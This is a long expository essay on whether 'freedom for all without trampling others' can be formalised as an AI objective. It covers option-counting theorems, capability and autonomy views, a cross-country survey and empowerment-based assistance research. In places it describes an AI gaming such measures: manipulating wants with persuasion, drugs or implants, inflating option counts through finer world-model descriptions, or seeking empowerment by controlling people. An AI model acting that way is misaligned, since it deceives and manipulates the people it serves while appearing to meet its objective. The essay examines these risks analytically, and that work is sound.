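# Self-determination as an AI objective: can "freedom for all without trampling others" be formalised?

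## The proposal and what a formula would have to settle

Self-determination is a person's ability to shape their own life by their own choices. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue aims people would endorse. Most of its plans for a very capable AI have the AI find out what is good for people, or what they want, and bring that about. A minority view makes self-determination the aim instead. The AI would make everyone as free as possible to decide for themselves, so long as nobody tramples on anybody else. Political philosophers have argued about earlier versions of this idea for centuries. A developer who wanted an AI to maximise this kind of freedom would have to turn the idea into an objective function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number so that the AI can look for the actions with the highest number. That rule would settle, one way or another, every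 question the wording leaves open.

### A sum of freedom scores, and a rule of restraint

In *Freedom Is All We Need*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Leo Glisic proposes an objective for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human: "Optimize how free every human feels, taking certain weighting and restrictions into account." Glisic disclaims professional expertise and calls the proposal a scaffolding. Each person has a freedom score between 0 and 1, and the AI maximises the sum, corrected for population size so that it cannot raise the total simply by adding people. The scores could come from a periodic survey in which everyone answers "How free do you feel?" on a scale of 1 to 10. They would also spread 100 points over the values they hold, to give the AI some idea of what to work on. Older people's scores weigh more, up to a plateau, so that children's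 scores count but do not determine what the AI does.

Glisic deliberately sums people's feelings of freedom. Glisic defines freedom as the extent to which a person can exercise their values, and conjectures that the feeling of freedom tracks this better than any list of values a person could write down. Two examples support the conjecture. A man does not feel unfree because he cannot levitate, which is impossible anyway, or because he may not rob his neighbour, which he has no wish to do. People feel less free only when an obstacle keeps them from something both possible and wanted.

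If, as in the robbery example, a prohibition takes away no freedom when nobody wants the forbidden thing, an AI can raise the score by removing the want instead of the prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates this problem with the contented slave, who would count as perfectly free because they want nothing that the master forbids. Glisic raises a related danger, that an AI might use persuasion, drugs or brain implants to produce the feeling of freedom without actual freedom. One remedy in the post is to require the AI to answer every question truthfully, so anybody could ask whether it had drugged them and, on hearing "yes", would presumably feel less free. This helps people who think to ask, but not someone whose wants really have changed and who does not mind when they learn how.

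The other restrictions protect the survey (anyone who did not vote, or voted under coercion, might get a score of zero), rule out a list of acts such as harming a human or separating loved ones without consent, and discourage the AI from lowering anyone's score. Where a reduction is unavoidable, the gains to others must exceed the loss by some multiple. This multiplier is the nearest thing in the post to "no trampling", but it lets the AI lower one person's score whenever others gain enough in total. If the multiple is 3, the AI may lower one person's score by 0.4 to raise the scores of 1,300 others by 0.001 each, since the total gain of 1.3 is more than three times 0.4. Only the list of forbidden acts, which nobody has written, could stop it.

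Readers of the post criticised its wording. One objected that one person's freedom to bring about a future conflicts with another's freedom to prevent it. Glisic answered that the AI would look for compromises, with each person getting perhaps 70% of their values fulfilled, then 75%, then 80%. That is plausible for noise or land, which come in degrees, but much less so for a dam that either floods the valley or doesn't. The same reader imagined someone who wishes for something on Monday and complains about its consequences on Tuesday. Glisic replied that the AI would put its effort where the return is highest, so volatile people would get less of it. In effect, Glisic conceded that a plain sum favours people whose freedom takes less effort to provide. Glisic also accepted the criticism that people who report how free they feel may really be reporting how satisfied they are.

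Elsewhere on the forum, the idea is for the AI to restrain itself. One contributor, assuming that researchers already knew how to give an AI any goal, called respect for human self-determination the only safe one, because an all-powerful AI with one culture's outlook would look like a tyrant to people who live differently. In reply to questions, the contributor said that such an AI would honestly tell a child its view of religion if the child asked, even against the parents' instructions, but would not set out to change the child's beliefs or stop the parents from taking the AI away. It would prevent a massacre but leave the responsible government in power. *The Dual Path Framework*, another forum proposal that puts self-determination first, adds an override for catastrophic harm, which might be limited to irreversible threats to human existence and require authorisation from several parties.

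Telling an AI not to override anyone is different from telling it to maximise everyone's freedom. An AI that does nothing would fully obey the first instruction but fail at the second.

### Why choice looks easier than values

People disagree about religion, family, risk and how to die, and they change their minds about all of these. The political philosopher John Rawls called such disagreement the fact of reasonable pluralism. A common approach in alignment has the AI learn what people prefer by watching what they do, but the same behaviour can have many explanations. A man who always takes the stairs may enjoy exercise or fear lifts. People who have never had much often learn to ask for little, so an AI that serves the preferences they reveal will help keep them deprived. Some preferences are also about how other people should live. There is a political problem as well, because somebody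 has to choose whose values the AI learns. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone of it, so building it into a powerful machine would impose it on the unconvinced.

Enlarging people's choices can avoid these problems only if freedom is measured without reference to what they want. An AI using such a measure could give a woman a train ticket and unlock her door without knowing where she will go. Glisic's measure does depend on what people want, since the AI in the post must first learn what each person values and then work on exactly that. Anyone who wants to avoid that step has to find a different measure, and then defend treating an option nobody wants as worth something.

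### Three things that "freedom" can mean

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two of the three senses of freedom, and a small addition brings in the third. A woman driving through town turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads. There are no roadblocks, and nobody is forcing her either way. She has freedom from interference, which Berlin called negative liberty in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and described in terms of which doors are open to a person.

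Now suppose that she smokes, cannot quit, and is hurrying to the tobacconist before it closes, although she knows the detour will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares deeply about. The roads are as open as before, yet it is odd to say she is in charge of the trip. She lacks autonomy, or self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom concerns the ability to act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic.

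The last sense applies if the cigarettes are no longer a factor but she has no fuel and no money. Nobody blocks the road, and she wholeheartedly wants to catch the train, but she cannot get to it. She lacks what the economist Amartya Sen's approach calls real freedom. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes it, real freedom is having all the means a person needs to do or be something if they wish, while formal freedom is only permission.

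An AI would do different work under each reading. If freedom means non-interference, it only has to clear roadblocks. Most theorists of that kind of liberty hold that a woman is unfree if someone else has locked her door, but merely unable to leave if a snowdrift has jammed it. An AI using their definition would have no reason to clear the snow. Real freedom would give it a reason to do so, and to provide resources such as fuel. Autonomy would have it address a smoker's addiction. Berlin saw danger in this last reading, because anyone who claims to know a person's true self can use that claim to justify bullying the actual person.

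These senses of freedom overlap. Poverty is a lack of means, but it can also be seen as interference, because the shopkeeper or the police will stop a customer who walks out with a jacket she has not paid for. The republican tradition holds that a slave is unfree even under a master who never interferes, because the master could, and this concern applies to any AI guardian with similar power. The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum proposed in 1967 that all these camps use one concept with three blanks: who is free, from what obstacles, to do or become what. A programmer would need to fill in all three, because "free" is an incomplete instruction without them.

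### States, actions, policies and bits

AI researchers who try to fill in the blanks nearly always start with the same few parts, which the example of the driver's trip is enough to illustrate.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In this example there are three states, with the driver at home, at the shop or at the station. An action is something she can do in a state, and her option set is the set of actions available to her there. At home, she can turn left or right. The AI's world model gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another. Left always leads to the shop, while right leads to the station with probability 0.9 and, because of roadworks, back home with probability 0.1. A policy is a rule that determines an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. If the driver's policy is to turn left 30% of the time and right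 70%, she ends up at the shop with probability 0.3, at the station with probability 0.63 and back home with probability 0.07. The AI also has a policy. If the AI clears the roadworks, her chance of reaching the station rises to 0.7, even though her own policy hasn't changed.

Discounting makes later results count for less. With a factor of 0.9 per year, a gain that arrives in five years counts for 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59, of its full value. Glisic left open what factor an AI should use when it could sacrifice some of a person's freedom today for more in five years, and the choice affects what the AI does. At 0.9, taking away 0.1 of someone's score for a year is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than about 0.17 for a year, five years later. At 0.99, a gain of 0.106 is enough.

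A bit is the unit of information. A free choice between two certain outcomes counts as one bit, and a choice between k such outcomes counts as log2(k) bits, so eight destinations give three bits and sixteen give four. Uncertainty is also measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, while an event that goes one way nine times in ten has only about 0.47, because an observer can usually guess the result.

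Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later state S,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. Take a simpler map with two roads and two destinations, and a driver who picks each road half the time. If the road decides the destination, her turn removes all the uncertainty and the mutual information is 1 bit. If diversions swap the destinations one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the figure drops to 0.53. If she lands in either place at random whatever she does, it is 0.

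The quantity depends on her policy as well as on the roads. A driver who always turns left scores 0 bits even when both roads are open and reliable, because an observer learns nothing from seeing her turn. Empowerment, the best-known measure in this family, avoids this problem by taking the largest value she could reach under any policy. Both measures give the same value whether she always turns left because of an addiction or because her children live there.

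### A quantity and a limit

In the slogan, "freedom for all" is a quantity to maximise, and "without trampling others" limits how the AI, or anyone else, may pursue it. Let F1(π), …, Fn(π) be the freedom of each of n people if the AI follows policy π, and let W be a rule that combines those n numbers into one. The AI then looks for the policy with the highest W(F1(π), …, Fn(π)) among those under which nobody is trampled.

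If trampling meant anything that lowers another person's F, a passenger who took the last seat on a train would be trampling on the next person in the queue, and almost every policy would be ruled out. The alternative is to define trampling by a separate list of rights, such as rights over one's body or home. A reader of the self-determination proposal did this and identified the limit with the non-aggression principle, on which people may do as they please provided they do not harm others or violate their rights. That rule is clear once someone has specified the rights, but much of the disagreement is about what those rights are. The formula must also settle whether the limit applies only to the AI's own actions or also requires it to stop people from trampling on each other, in which case it would have to watch them and sometimes overpower them.

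A formula therefore has to answer at least these questions.

1. What does F measure? It could be a feeling, the absence of interference, the means to act, or control over what happens next.
2. For whom? The n people might include children at full weight, or people not yet born. Under Glisic's population correction the AI would encourage a birth only if it expected the child to have an above-average score.
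3. How does W combine people? Take three people with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the last of them ill. A cure would lift the patient to 0.8 and the average from 0.7 to 0.87, but the patient's death would lift the average to 0.9. Glisic noticed this defect in averages and preferred the sum, which has troubles of its own.
4. Compared with what? A loss is a loss relative to something, and one candidate is a reference policy, the AI behaviour with which actual behaviour is compared. If an AI keeps a road clear for ten years and then stops, the driver is worse off than last year and no worse off than if the AI had never existed.
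5. Are the choices the person's own? *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a forum essay, starts from the observation that outside influences shape human intentions, and describes how an AI that helps someone choose can gradually remove alternatives from consideration. Every road stays open in that case, and the driver stops thinking of most of them.

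## Measuring freedom by the options a person has

A driver who can reach eight places seems freer than one who can reach only two, and an observer can tell this without knowing where either wants to go. The simplest proposal for F is therefore the number of options a person has. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that counting options is the only measure that satisfies three modest-looking assumptions about freedom.

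### Three axioms and a theorem

Take a finite list of alternatives and a ranking that compares option sets by how much freedom they offer. The ranking has to be transitive (if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B as C, then A offers at least as much as C), but it may leave some pairs of sets uncompared. The axioms are:

- All sets with a single option offer equal freedom. Someone who can only go to the dentist is exactly as free as someone who can only go to the beach.
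- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets leaves their order unchanged, and so does removing an option that both contain.

The only ranking that satisfies all three is the one that counts options. Foster's (2010) *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* gives a short proof, illustrated here with two sets of destinations, {shop, station} and {park, beach}. The shop alone ties with the park alone, so after adding the station to both, {shop, station} ties with {park, station}. The station alone ties with the beach alone, so after adding the park to both, {park, station} ties with {park, beach}. Therefore {shop, station} ties with {park, beach}, even though they share no options. The same substitutions work for larger sets, so any two sets of equal size tie.

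When two sets differ in size, the larger one ranks higher. {shop, station} ranks above {shop}, and adding the park to both keeps that order, so {shop, station, park} ranks above {shop, park}. A third option is therefore a gain, and so is a fourth or a fifth. Any set of five options ranks above any set of three, because three of the five tie with the smaller set, and the full five rank above those three.

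Pattanaik and Xu call their axioms plausible but the result a "naive principle of simply counting", so their theorem is close to an impossibility result. Anyone who finds counting too crude has to reject an axiom that seems plausible, because no subtler ranking satisfies all of them.

Foster weakened the assumptions one at a time to find which one leads to counting. If a second option only has to not reduce freedom, the one additional possibility is a useless ranking on which all sets tie. If the axiom about shared options covers adding them but not removing them, rankings that count up to some ceiling also become possible, so that with a ceiling of three a fourth option adds nothing. Counting survives in some form as long as all single options tie. Foster concludes that the theorem describes someone who knows only that the options are different, which leaves little to do except count them.

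The theorem also only ranks option sets, without measuring how much more freedom one gives than another. The number of options and its logarithm, which is measured in bits, rank one person's option sets identically, but they can give different results when an AI adds up freedom across people. Going from 2 options to 4 adds two options, or one bit, while going from 100 to 110 adds ten options but only about 0.14 bits.

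### Duplicates and dreadful options

Suppose a town has one red bus and the council buys a blue one that is otherwise identical. If freedom is measured by the number of options, a resident who can take either bus has gained as much freedom as if the council had opened a railway. An AI that maximised this number would have good reason to add near-duplicates like the blue bus instead of railways, because they are easier to provide.

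Sen objected that counting options takes no account of how good they are. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a person who can have only a rotten apple and another who can have only a good one, who are equally free by this measure. Three jobs a person would hate also count the same as three they would love. An AI using this measure could close a good hospital, open two filthy ones, and record an increase in freedom.

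A defender of counting can reply that someone with three hateful jobs to choose from is badly off but still has three options. This is a reasonable reply about bad jobs, but it doesn't address the bus example, where the question is whether the resident has two options at all.

### What counts as one option

Suppose Ana can drive to a shop or a station, with one road to each. Six different trains leave from the station. Bea can drive to a shop, a park or a beach, with two roads to each.

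| What counts as one option | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Each place she can drive to | 2 | 3 |
| Each place, but every train separately | 7 | 3 |
| Each combination of place and road | 2 | 6 |

Neither town changes from row to row, yet Ana has more than twice as many options as Bea in one row and a third as many in another. Somebody has to decide whether trains and roads matter, and the theorem doesn't settle this because it takes a finished list of alternatives as given. For an AI, the list comes from the world model. If the AI builds that model itself and its score depends on the count, it can raise everyone's measured freedom by describing their lives in finer detail.

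The same difficulty arises in the theory of action. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) describes a driver who, by moving an arm, extends it out of the window and so signals a turn. On Alvin Goldman's theory, the driver has performed three acts, or perhaps infinitely many, since there is no end to the descriptions one could give. On Donald Davidson's theory, the driver has performed one act, a bodily movement, with three descriptions.

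The political philosopher Ian Carter needs Davidson's answer because his measure of freedom depends on counting actions. Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) builds on a formula by Hillel Steiner, in which a person's freedom is the number of actions nobody prevents them from performing, divided by the total of those actions and the ones they are prevented from performing. The fraction is meaningless if there are infinitely many actions. Counting bodily movements reduces the numbers but leaves out what the movements bring about. Carter wants to credit a person who can start an avalanche by clapping with more freedom than one who cannot, so he weights each movement by how much space and time its foreseeable consequences take up. Where two actions would bring about the same events, such as firing the same shot with the left or right hand, the overlap counts once.

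This method would also roughly handle the repainted bus, since both buses carry the passenger along the same path. But it makes the clap worth more if the snow covers a larger empty valley, and the size of the valley is hard to connect with anyone's self-determination. Cote objects instead that Carter, by relying on the metaphysics of action, neglects the link between people's freedom and the diversity of their options.

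### Bringing preferences back in

Most of the economists' repairs drop the axiom that all sets containing only one option offer equal freedom. The standard approach in economics, the indirect-utility rule, ranks an option set by the best option in it, judged by the person's own preferences. Rotten apples and repainted buses then add nothing, because they don't improve on the best option. But the same is true of every option except the person's favourite. In Foster's example, Jill is a graduate who could enter any profession and would choose civil engineering. By this rule, she would be just as free in a society that allowed her only engineering. An AI scored by the rule could close every other career to her without lowering its score, as long as it predicted her choice correctly. It would also have to learn what she wants, which counting options avoids.

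Foster shows that if sets of options are ranked by the average of their quality and quantity, adding the same option to two sets can reverse their order. In his example, a set's quality is the number of alternatives that its best option beats or ties with. One set has three options and a quality of 7, so its average is 5. Another has four options and a quality of 5, so its average is 4.5. Adding a new option with a quality of 8 to both sets raises the averages to 6 and 6.5, which reverses the order. Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied rankings that use quantity only to break ties in quality, or quality only to break ties in quantity. The quality-first ranking also reverses in Foster's example, because the new option becomes the best in both sets and the larger set then ranks higher. The quantity-first ranking keeps its order, but it ranks two rotten apples above one good one.

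David Kreps had proposed another reason to value unchosen options in 1979, namely that people are unsure what they will want. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, give the simplest case. Someone who prefers x to y today may prefer y by the time they have to choose, so having both is better than having x alone. Kenneth Arrow later attached probabilities to the preferences a person might turn out to have. If preference i has probability pᵢ and gives option x the utility uᵢ(x), an option set A is worth

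V(A) = Σᵢ pᵢ · max uᵢ(x), with the maximum taken over the options x in A.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that Jill will prefer teaching and a 40% chance that she will prefer engineering, and that the job she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other 0.5. Teaching alone is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, while having both options is worth 1, so the option of engineering adds 0.2. If an AI studies Jill until it is 99% sure that she will prefer teaching, the option of engineering adds only 0.005. On this formula, the better an AI knows someone, the less reason it has to leave them a choice, which seems backwards for an objective meant to let people decide.

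One way to avoid this is to ignore the AI's predictions about Jill and consider the preferences a reasonable person in her position might have. Pattanaik and Xu took this approach in 1998, as did Robert Sugden. In the version that Ferreira and colleagues describe, a set's score against a rival is the number of its options that are at least as good as everything in the rival set, according to at least one reasonable preference. For example, {good apple, good orange} beats {good apple, rotten apple} by two to one. Some reasonable people like apples best and others like oranges best, so both options in the first set count, but only the good apple counts in the second. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable. Foster imagines a society that regards most occupations as inappropriate for women. If its members also drew up the list of reasonable preferences for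 a woman, removing engineering from Jill's options might not reduce her measured freedom.

Foster's own proposal, effective freedom, also uses a collection of possible preferences, but counts one set of options as offering at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every one of those preferences. Suppose Jill might rank teaching first and engineering second, or the reverse, but puts law last either way. Then {teaching, engineering} offers more freedom than {teaching, law}, and removing law from the full set of three leaves her as free as before. But {teaching} and {engineering} can't be ranked, because her possible preferences disagree about which is better. Leaving them unranked is sensible in Jill's case, but an AI that has to pick an action needs a way to decide between such sets too.

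Foster can fill the gaps by counting every alternative that, under every possible preference, is no better than something in the set. With only one possible preference, the result is the indirect-utility rule. With every logically possible preference included, even one for rotten apples, the result is Pattanaik and Xu's simple count. So the choice between counting options and satisfying preferences is partly a choice of how many preferences to consider.

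None of this settles how to treat near-duplicates that a reasonable person might care about. For that, Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proposed in 2002 to measure diversity directly. Each feature that options can have gets a weight, and a set's score is the total weight of the features that at least one of its options has. If being a bus and being a train each weigh 1 and each colour weighs 0.1, a red bus and a blue bus together score 1.2, while a red bus and a blue train score 2.2. This correctly treats the two buses as near-duplicates without using anyone's preferences. But the score depends on the weights, so someone who thought colour mattered more than the mode of transport would get a different one.

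### Carter's case for leaving value out

Carter thinks a measure of freedom should not depend on how valuable the options are, because freedom has non-specific value. This is Carter's term for value that does not come only from the particular things a person is free to do. Money has it too, since people want more money before they know what they will buy. Cote reports several of Carter's arguments. One is that a newly released prisoner is overjoyed to be free without having anything particular in mind to do. Another is that people's aims change, so they have reason to want room for aims they don't have yet.

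In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), Carter adds that measuring freedom by the value of a person's options makes talk of overall freedom redundant. If being freer just means having more valuable options, we may as well discuss those valuable things directly. Cote, who rejects Carter's method, agrees that the quality of a person's options affects how valuable their freedom is rather than how much they have.

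Sugden objects that any way of measuring quantities of action already reflects somebody's values, so nobody can measure overall freedom neutrally. Carter concedes that this may be true of the choice of measure, but replies that the definition of overall freedom should contain no ethical terms, even though there can be ethical reasons for choosing it. This distinction is useful for an AI because developers would make the value judgement once and in public, when they decided to measure, say, physical extension, and the AI would not have to judge whether Jill's options are any good.

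Even so, the comparison with money supports Carter only up to a point. Money is useful before people know what they will buy because shops sell things that people want. If every shop in a town sold only rotten apples, having more money there wouldn't help. Uncertainty about future aims is a good reason to keep many options open, but it gives little reason to keep options that serve no aim anybody is likely to have.

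### How people judge option sets

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether ordinary people think about freedom in any of these ways. In March 2021 they surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, two identical men who need a low-risk operation and four days in hospital to recover. Each man's insurance plan lists the hospitals he can use and gives each a percentage rating for staff and for comfort. The surgery is equally good at every hospital. For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants answered which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered.

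The researchers inferred that participants valued freedom in itself if they preferred the plan they thought offered more freedom, even though they thought its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. Nearly everyone faced at least one pair of plans that allowed this test. Of these participants, 85% favoured the freer plan at least once and 58% did so at least three times. Across all such pairs, participants favoured the freer plan 48% of the time. Among those who thought a freer plan's best hospital was strictly worse, about a third still preferred such a plan at least once. Keeping options open in case tastes change cannot explain all of this, because the pattern also appeared when the extra hospital was worse on both ratings than one already in the plan.

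Ferreira and colleagues compared each participant's answers with the predictions of 23 rules for ranking the plans and picked the closest fit. When participants judged which plan offered more freedom, 68% fitted a rule based mainly on size, including 38% who fitted plain counting. Only 11% fitted the indirect-utility rule or a relative of it, and 3% fitted a rule based on reasonable preferences. When they judged which plan was better overall, 16% fitted a rule based mainly on size, 37% fitted indirect utility or a relative, and 16% fitted a rule based on reasonable preferences. The most common single rule for these overall judgements, indirect utility, fitted 14% of people. After adjustment for differences between the samples, the share who ranked freedom mainly by size ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal.

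The survey also tested the hard cases for counting. When a plan with two hospitals gained a nearly identical third, 73% said that it now offered more freedom. When the third hospital was much worse, with ratings of 20% and 30% against about 70% and 90% for the others, 55% still said that the larger plan offered more freedom, but only 25% thought it was better, and 28% thought it was worse. Participants were much more divided on the axiom that the theorem depends on. When one man's plan had a single hospital that scored 80% on both ratings and another man's had a single hospital that scored 60%, 55% said that the men were equally free, and 42% said that the man with the better hospital had more freedom.

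Participants judged strangers' insurance plans with at most three hospitals each and had nothing at stake, so their answers are little evidence about the harm that very large menus can do. The answers also depended somewhat on what participants were asked first. Plain counting fitted 42% of those who began with the freedom question, but 34% of those who first had to name the best hospital. In an earlier laboratory experiment, Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, two members of the same team, found that people valued a set of options less than its best member, possibly because they feared choosing badly. The survey is fairly good evidence that many people use the word "freedom" for something close to a count. It is also evidence against maximising that count on their behalf, because most of them used some other standard to decide which plan was better.

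Mr Green is certain to get into the hospital he picks. As Foster notes, Bossert pointed out in 2000 that Pattanaik and Xu's framework assumes this kind of complete control in general. Real options are seldom so reliable, yet a road that gets the driver to the station one time in a hundred would add as much to the count as one that gets her there every time.

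## Measuring freedom by control over what happens

Empowerment measures how much control a person has over what happens, so an unreliable road adds less to it than a reliable one. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a useful goal for any animal or robot, whatever its task. They had noticed that chimpanzees compete for status, that people want money, and that players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. Status, money and available moves all make it possible to do many different things later.

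### Four doors

Klyubin and colleagues treat the link between an agent's actions and what happens next as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The actions are the message, and the later state is what arrives at the other end, possibly garbled. Mutual information measures how much of the message gets through if the agent chooses its actions in a particular way. Empowerment is the most that could get through under any way of choosing:

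E = max I(A; S), with the maximum taken over all the probabilities the agent could give to its actions.

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S is the state n steps later. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel.

Suppose a woman is in a hallway with four doors and has to go through one of them, so n is 1.

- If all four doors are open and each leads to a different room, she could pick each door a quarter of the time, and the room she ended up in would reveal exactly which door she took. Her empowerment is 2 bits.
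- If two of the doors are locked, it is 1 bit.
- If all four are open but each leads to a random room, the room reveals nothing about the door, however she chooses. Her empowerment is 0 bits.

Counting open doors would give 4, 2 and 4. Empowerment also measures partial control. If each door leads to its own room 70% of the time and to each of the other three 10% of the time, she has about 0.64 bits, less than the 1 bit she would have with two reliable doors. If the driver can either stay at home or try a road that works one time in a hundred, she has about 0.005 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reliable road.

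The figures depend on what else the woman can do. If she can also stay in the hallway, they become 2.32, 1.58 and 1 bit. The last is no longer zero because she controls whether she leaves, even though she can't control which room she enters.

If all the doors are open and she always takes the first one, she still has 2 bits of empowerment, because the definition takes a maximum. Klyubin and colleagues describe empowerment as an agent's potential to change the world, which can differ from the change it actually makes.

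When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. It therefore ranks situations in the same way as counting, but counts outcomes instead of options. A red bus and a blue bus to the same stop are one outcome, unless the world model records which bus the passenger took. The choice of what to record still matters a great deal, as one of the original experiments shows. On an endless grid, an agent that can move one square at a time or stand still can reach 61 squares in five steps, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. When Klyubin and colleagues added an immovable box, it blocked some paths and lowered the figure to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the box's final position was now part of the outcome. An AI could therefore increase a person's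 empowerment by giving her more objects to move, even if she had no use for them.

In this experiment, the pushable box added nothing to the agent's empowerment if the agent couldn't perceive it, because Klyubin and colleagues measured outcomes at the agent's own sensors. That seems reasonable, since people get little from control they never notice. In the LessWrong post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues for empowerment as an objective for AI, but points out that by this measure a mirror would be very empowering, because it shows every movement a person makes. Later researchers often measure outcomes as states of the world instead.

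### Empowering somebody else

The agents in these experiments sought empowerment for themselves. This would be a dangerous goal for a powerful AI because the AI could pursue it by controlling people. An AI assistant could instead maximise the empowerment of the person it serves. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani explored this idea in 2017, as Heitzig and Potham recount in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

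Capacity is hard to compute because the number of possible action sequences grows very quickly with their length. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues used a shortcut in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*. Their program simulated a person acting at random many times and measured how widely the final states were spread. They tested this on a grid where an assistant could move blocks out of the way of a simulated person trying to reach a goal. But the spread of final states is only a rough substitute for control. The woman whose doors lead to random rooms would have widely spread final states even though she controls none of them.

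Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques published another version in 2022, in which the assistant tries to increase the number of states another agent can reach. In their experiments, according to Cannell, the assistant opened a door for the other agent and moved out of its way in a maze without knowing what the agent wanted. But when the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the agent from entering a tunnel because the agent would have had fewer choices there, even though the reward was at the end. In a game of tag, where assistants had to protect an agent from pursuers, maximising the agent's choices worked better than training the assistants directly on the task. Cannell thinks this is because choices gave the assistants more frequent feedback.

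### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, dropped the maximum from the definition. Their measure, effective empowerment, uses the way the person actually behaves:

EE = expected value of Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ), summed over all time steps t from 0 onwards.

In this formula, aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the state she is in, and s⁺ is a state at some randomly chosen later time. The factor γ discounts later steps and also determines how far ahead s⁺ tends to be. Because the formula sums over time steps, the assistant has a reason to make her actions matter now and to help her reach situations where they will matter.

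This change makes the measure much easier to estimate, because the assistant can learn from what it sees the person do. Myers and colleagues train a neural network to estimate how likely various future states are, with and without the person's latest action as an input. The assistant earns a reward when including the action changes the estimate a lot.

They also proved a theorem that links effective empowerment to how well people achieve their goals. Let J be the person's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average covers all the goals she might have. Then

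√EE ≤ (β/e) · J,

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how consistently she picks actions that serve her goal. At β = 0 she would act at random, and as β grows she picks the best action more and more reliably. If effective empowerment is 0.25 (measured with natural logarithms) and β is 10, for example, her average reward must be at least 0.14.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. One is that every way of dividing her concern among the states of the world is equally likely. If the world model includes the position of her lamp and the health of her child, she is as likely to care about the lamp's position as about her child's health. Another is that every state is reachable under some combination of her policy and the assistant's, which fails wherever something irreversible can happen, such as a death. She must also choose in the particular noisy way that β describes, and γ must be close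 to 1.

Even then, the theorem guarantees only a minimum average reward. In the example, increasing effective empowerment from 0.25 to 0.36 raises this minimum from 0.14 to 0.16, but her actual average reward could fall from 0.8 to 0.5 without contradicting the theorem.

The proof also shows how far the measure is from measuring control. It relies on the fact that, in the very long run, where the person ends up depends on her goal and not on any single action. Her action carries information about the distant future because it reveals her goal. Klyubin and colleagues had noted that capacity is causal, because it assumes that the agent can set its actions freely, whereas mutual information is symmetric and doesn't show what causes what.

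The new method did about as well as Du's on the original grid with two blocks, although it learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while Du's method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate people. In a cramped kitchen, the average reward was 91 with the new method, 69 with an assistant that acted at random, 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward, and 5 with Du's method. In another kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although a second pot was nearly full. A supporter of self-determination would hope to see an assistant follow the cook's lead like this. But the comparison isn't a strong argument against learning what people want, because the assistant that inferred rewards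 was a weak baseline, scoring lower than one that acted at random.

Myers and colleagues didn't test the method with real people, and their assistant needs to observe everything the person does. They also warn that what empowers a person can conflict with what she wants. Having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having one for that reason. Reversing the sign of the objective would make the assistant disempower someone, such as a political opponent. Even with the right sign, helping one person can reduce other people's control, which is the subject of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025).

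### Stopping at the next decision

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

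Their training method needs only a collection of finished programs. For each program, they pick a random point and ask a language model how likely the text that follows is. Language models handle text in small pieces called tokens. The rule is to take the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation) < η,

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole continuation and η is a threshold the researchers choose. They then train the assistant to write exactly that much and stop. Suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3. The probability of the whole continuation falls from 0.95 to 0.86, 0.81 and then 0.24. With η at 0.32, the continuation must be at least about 80% likely, so the assistant learns to stop after the third token. The sudden drop at the fourth suggests that the programmer has reached a decision.

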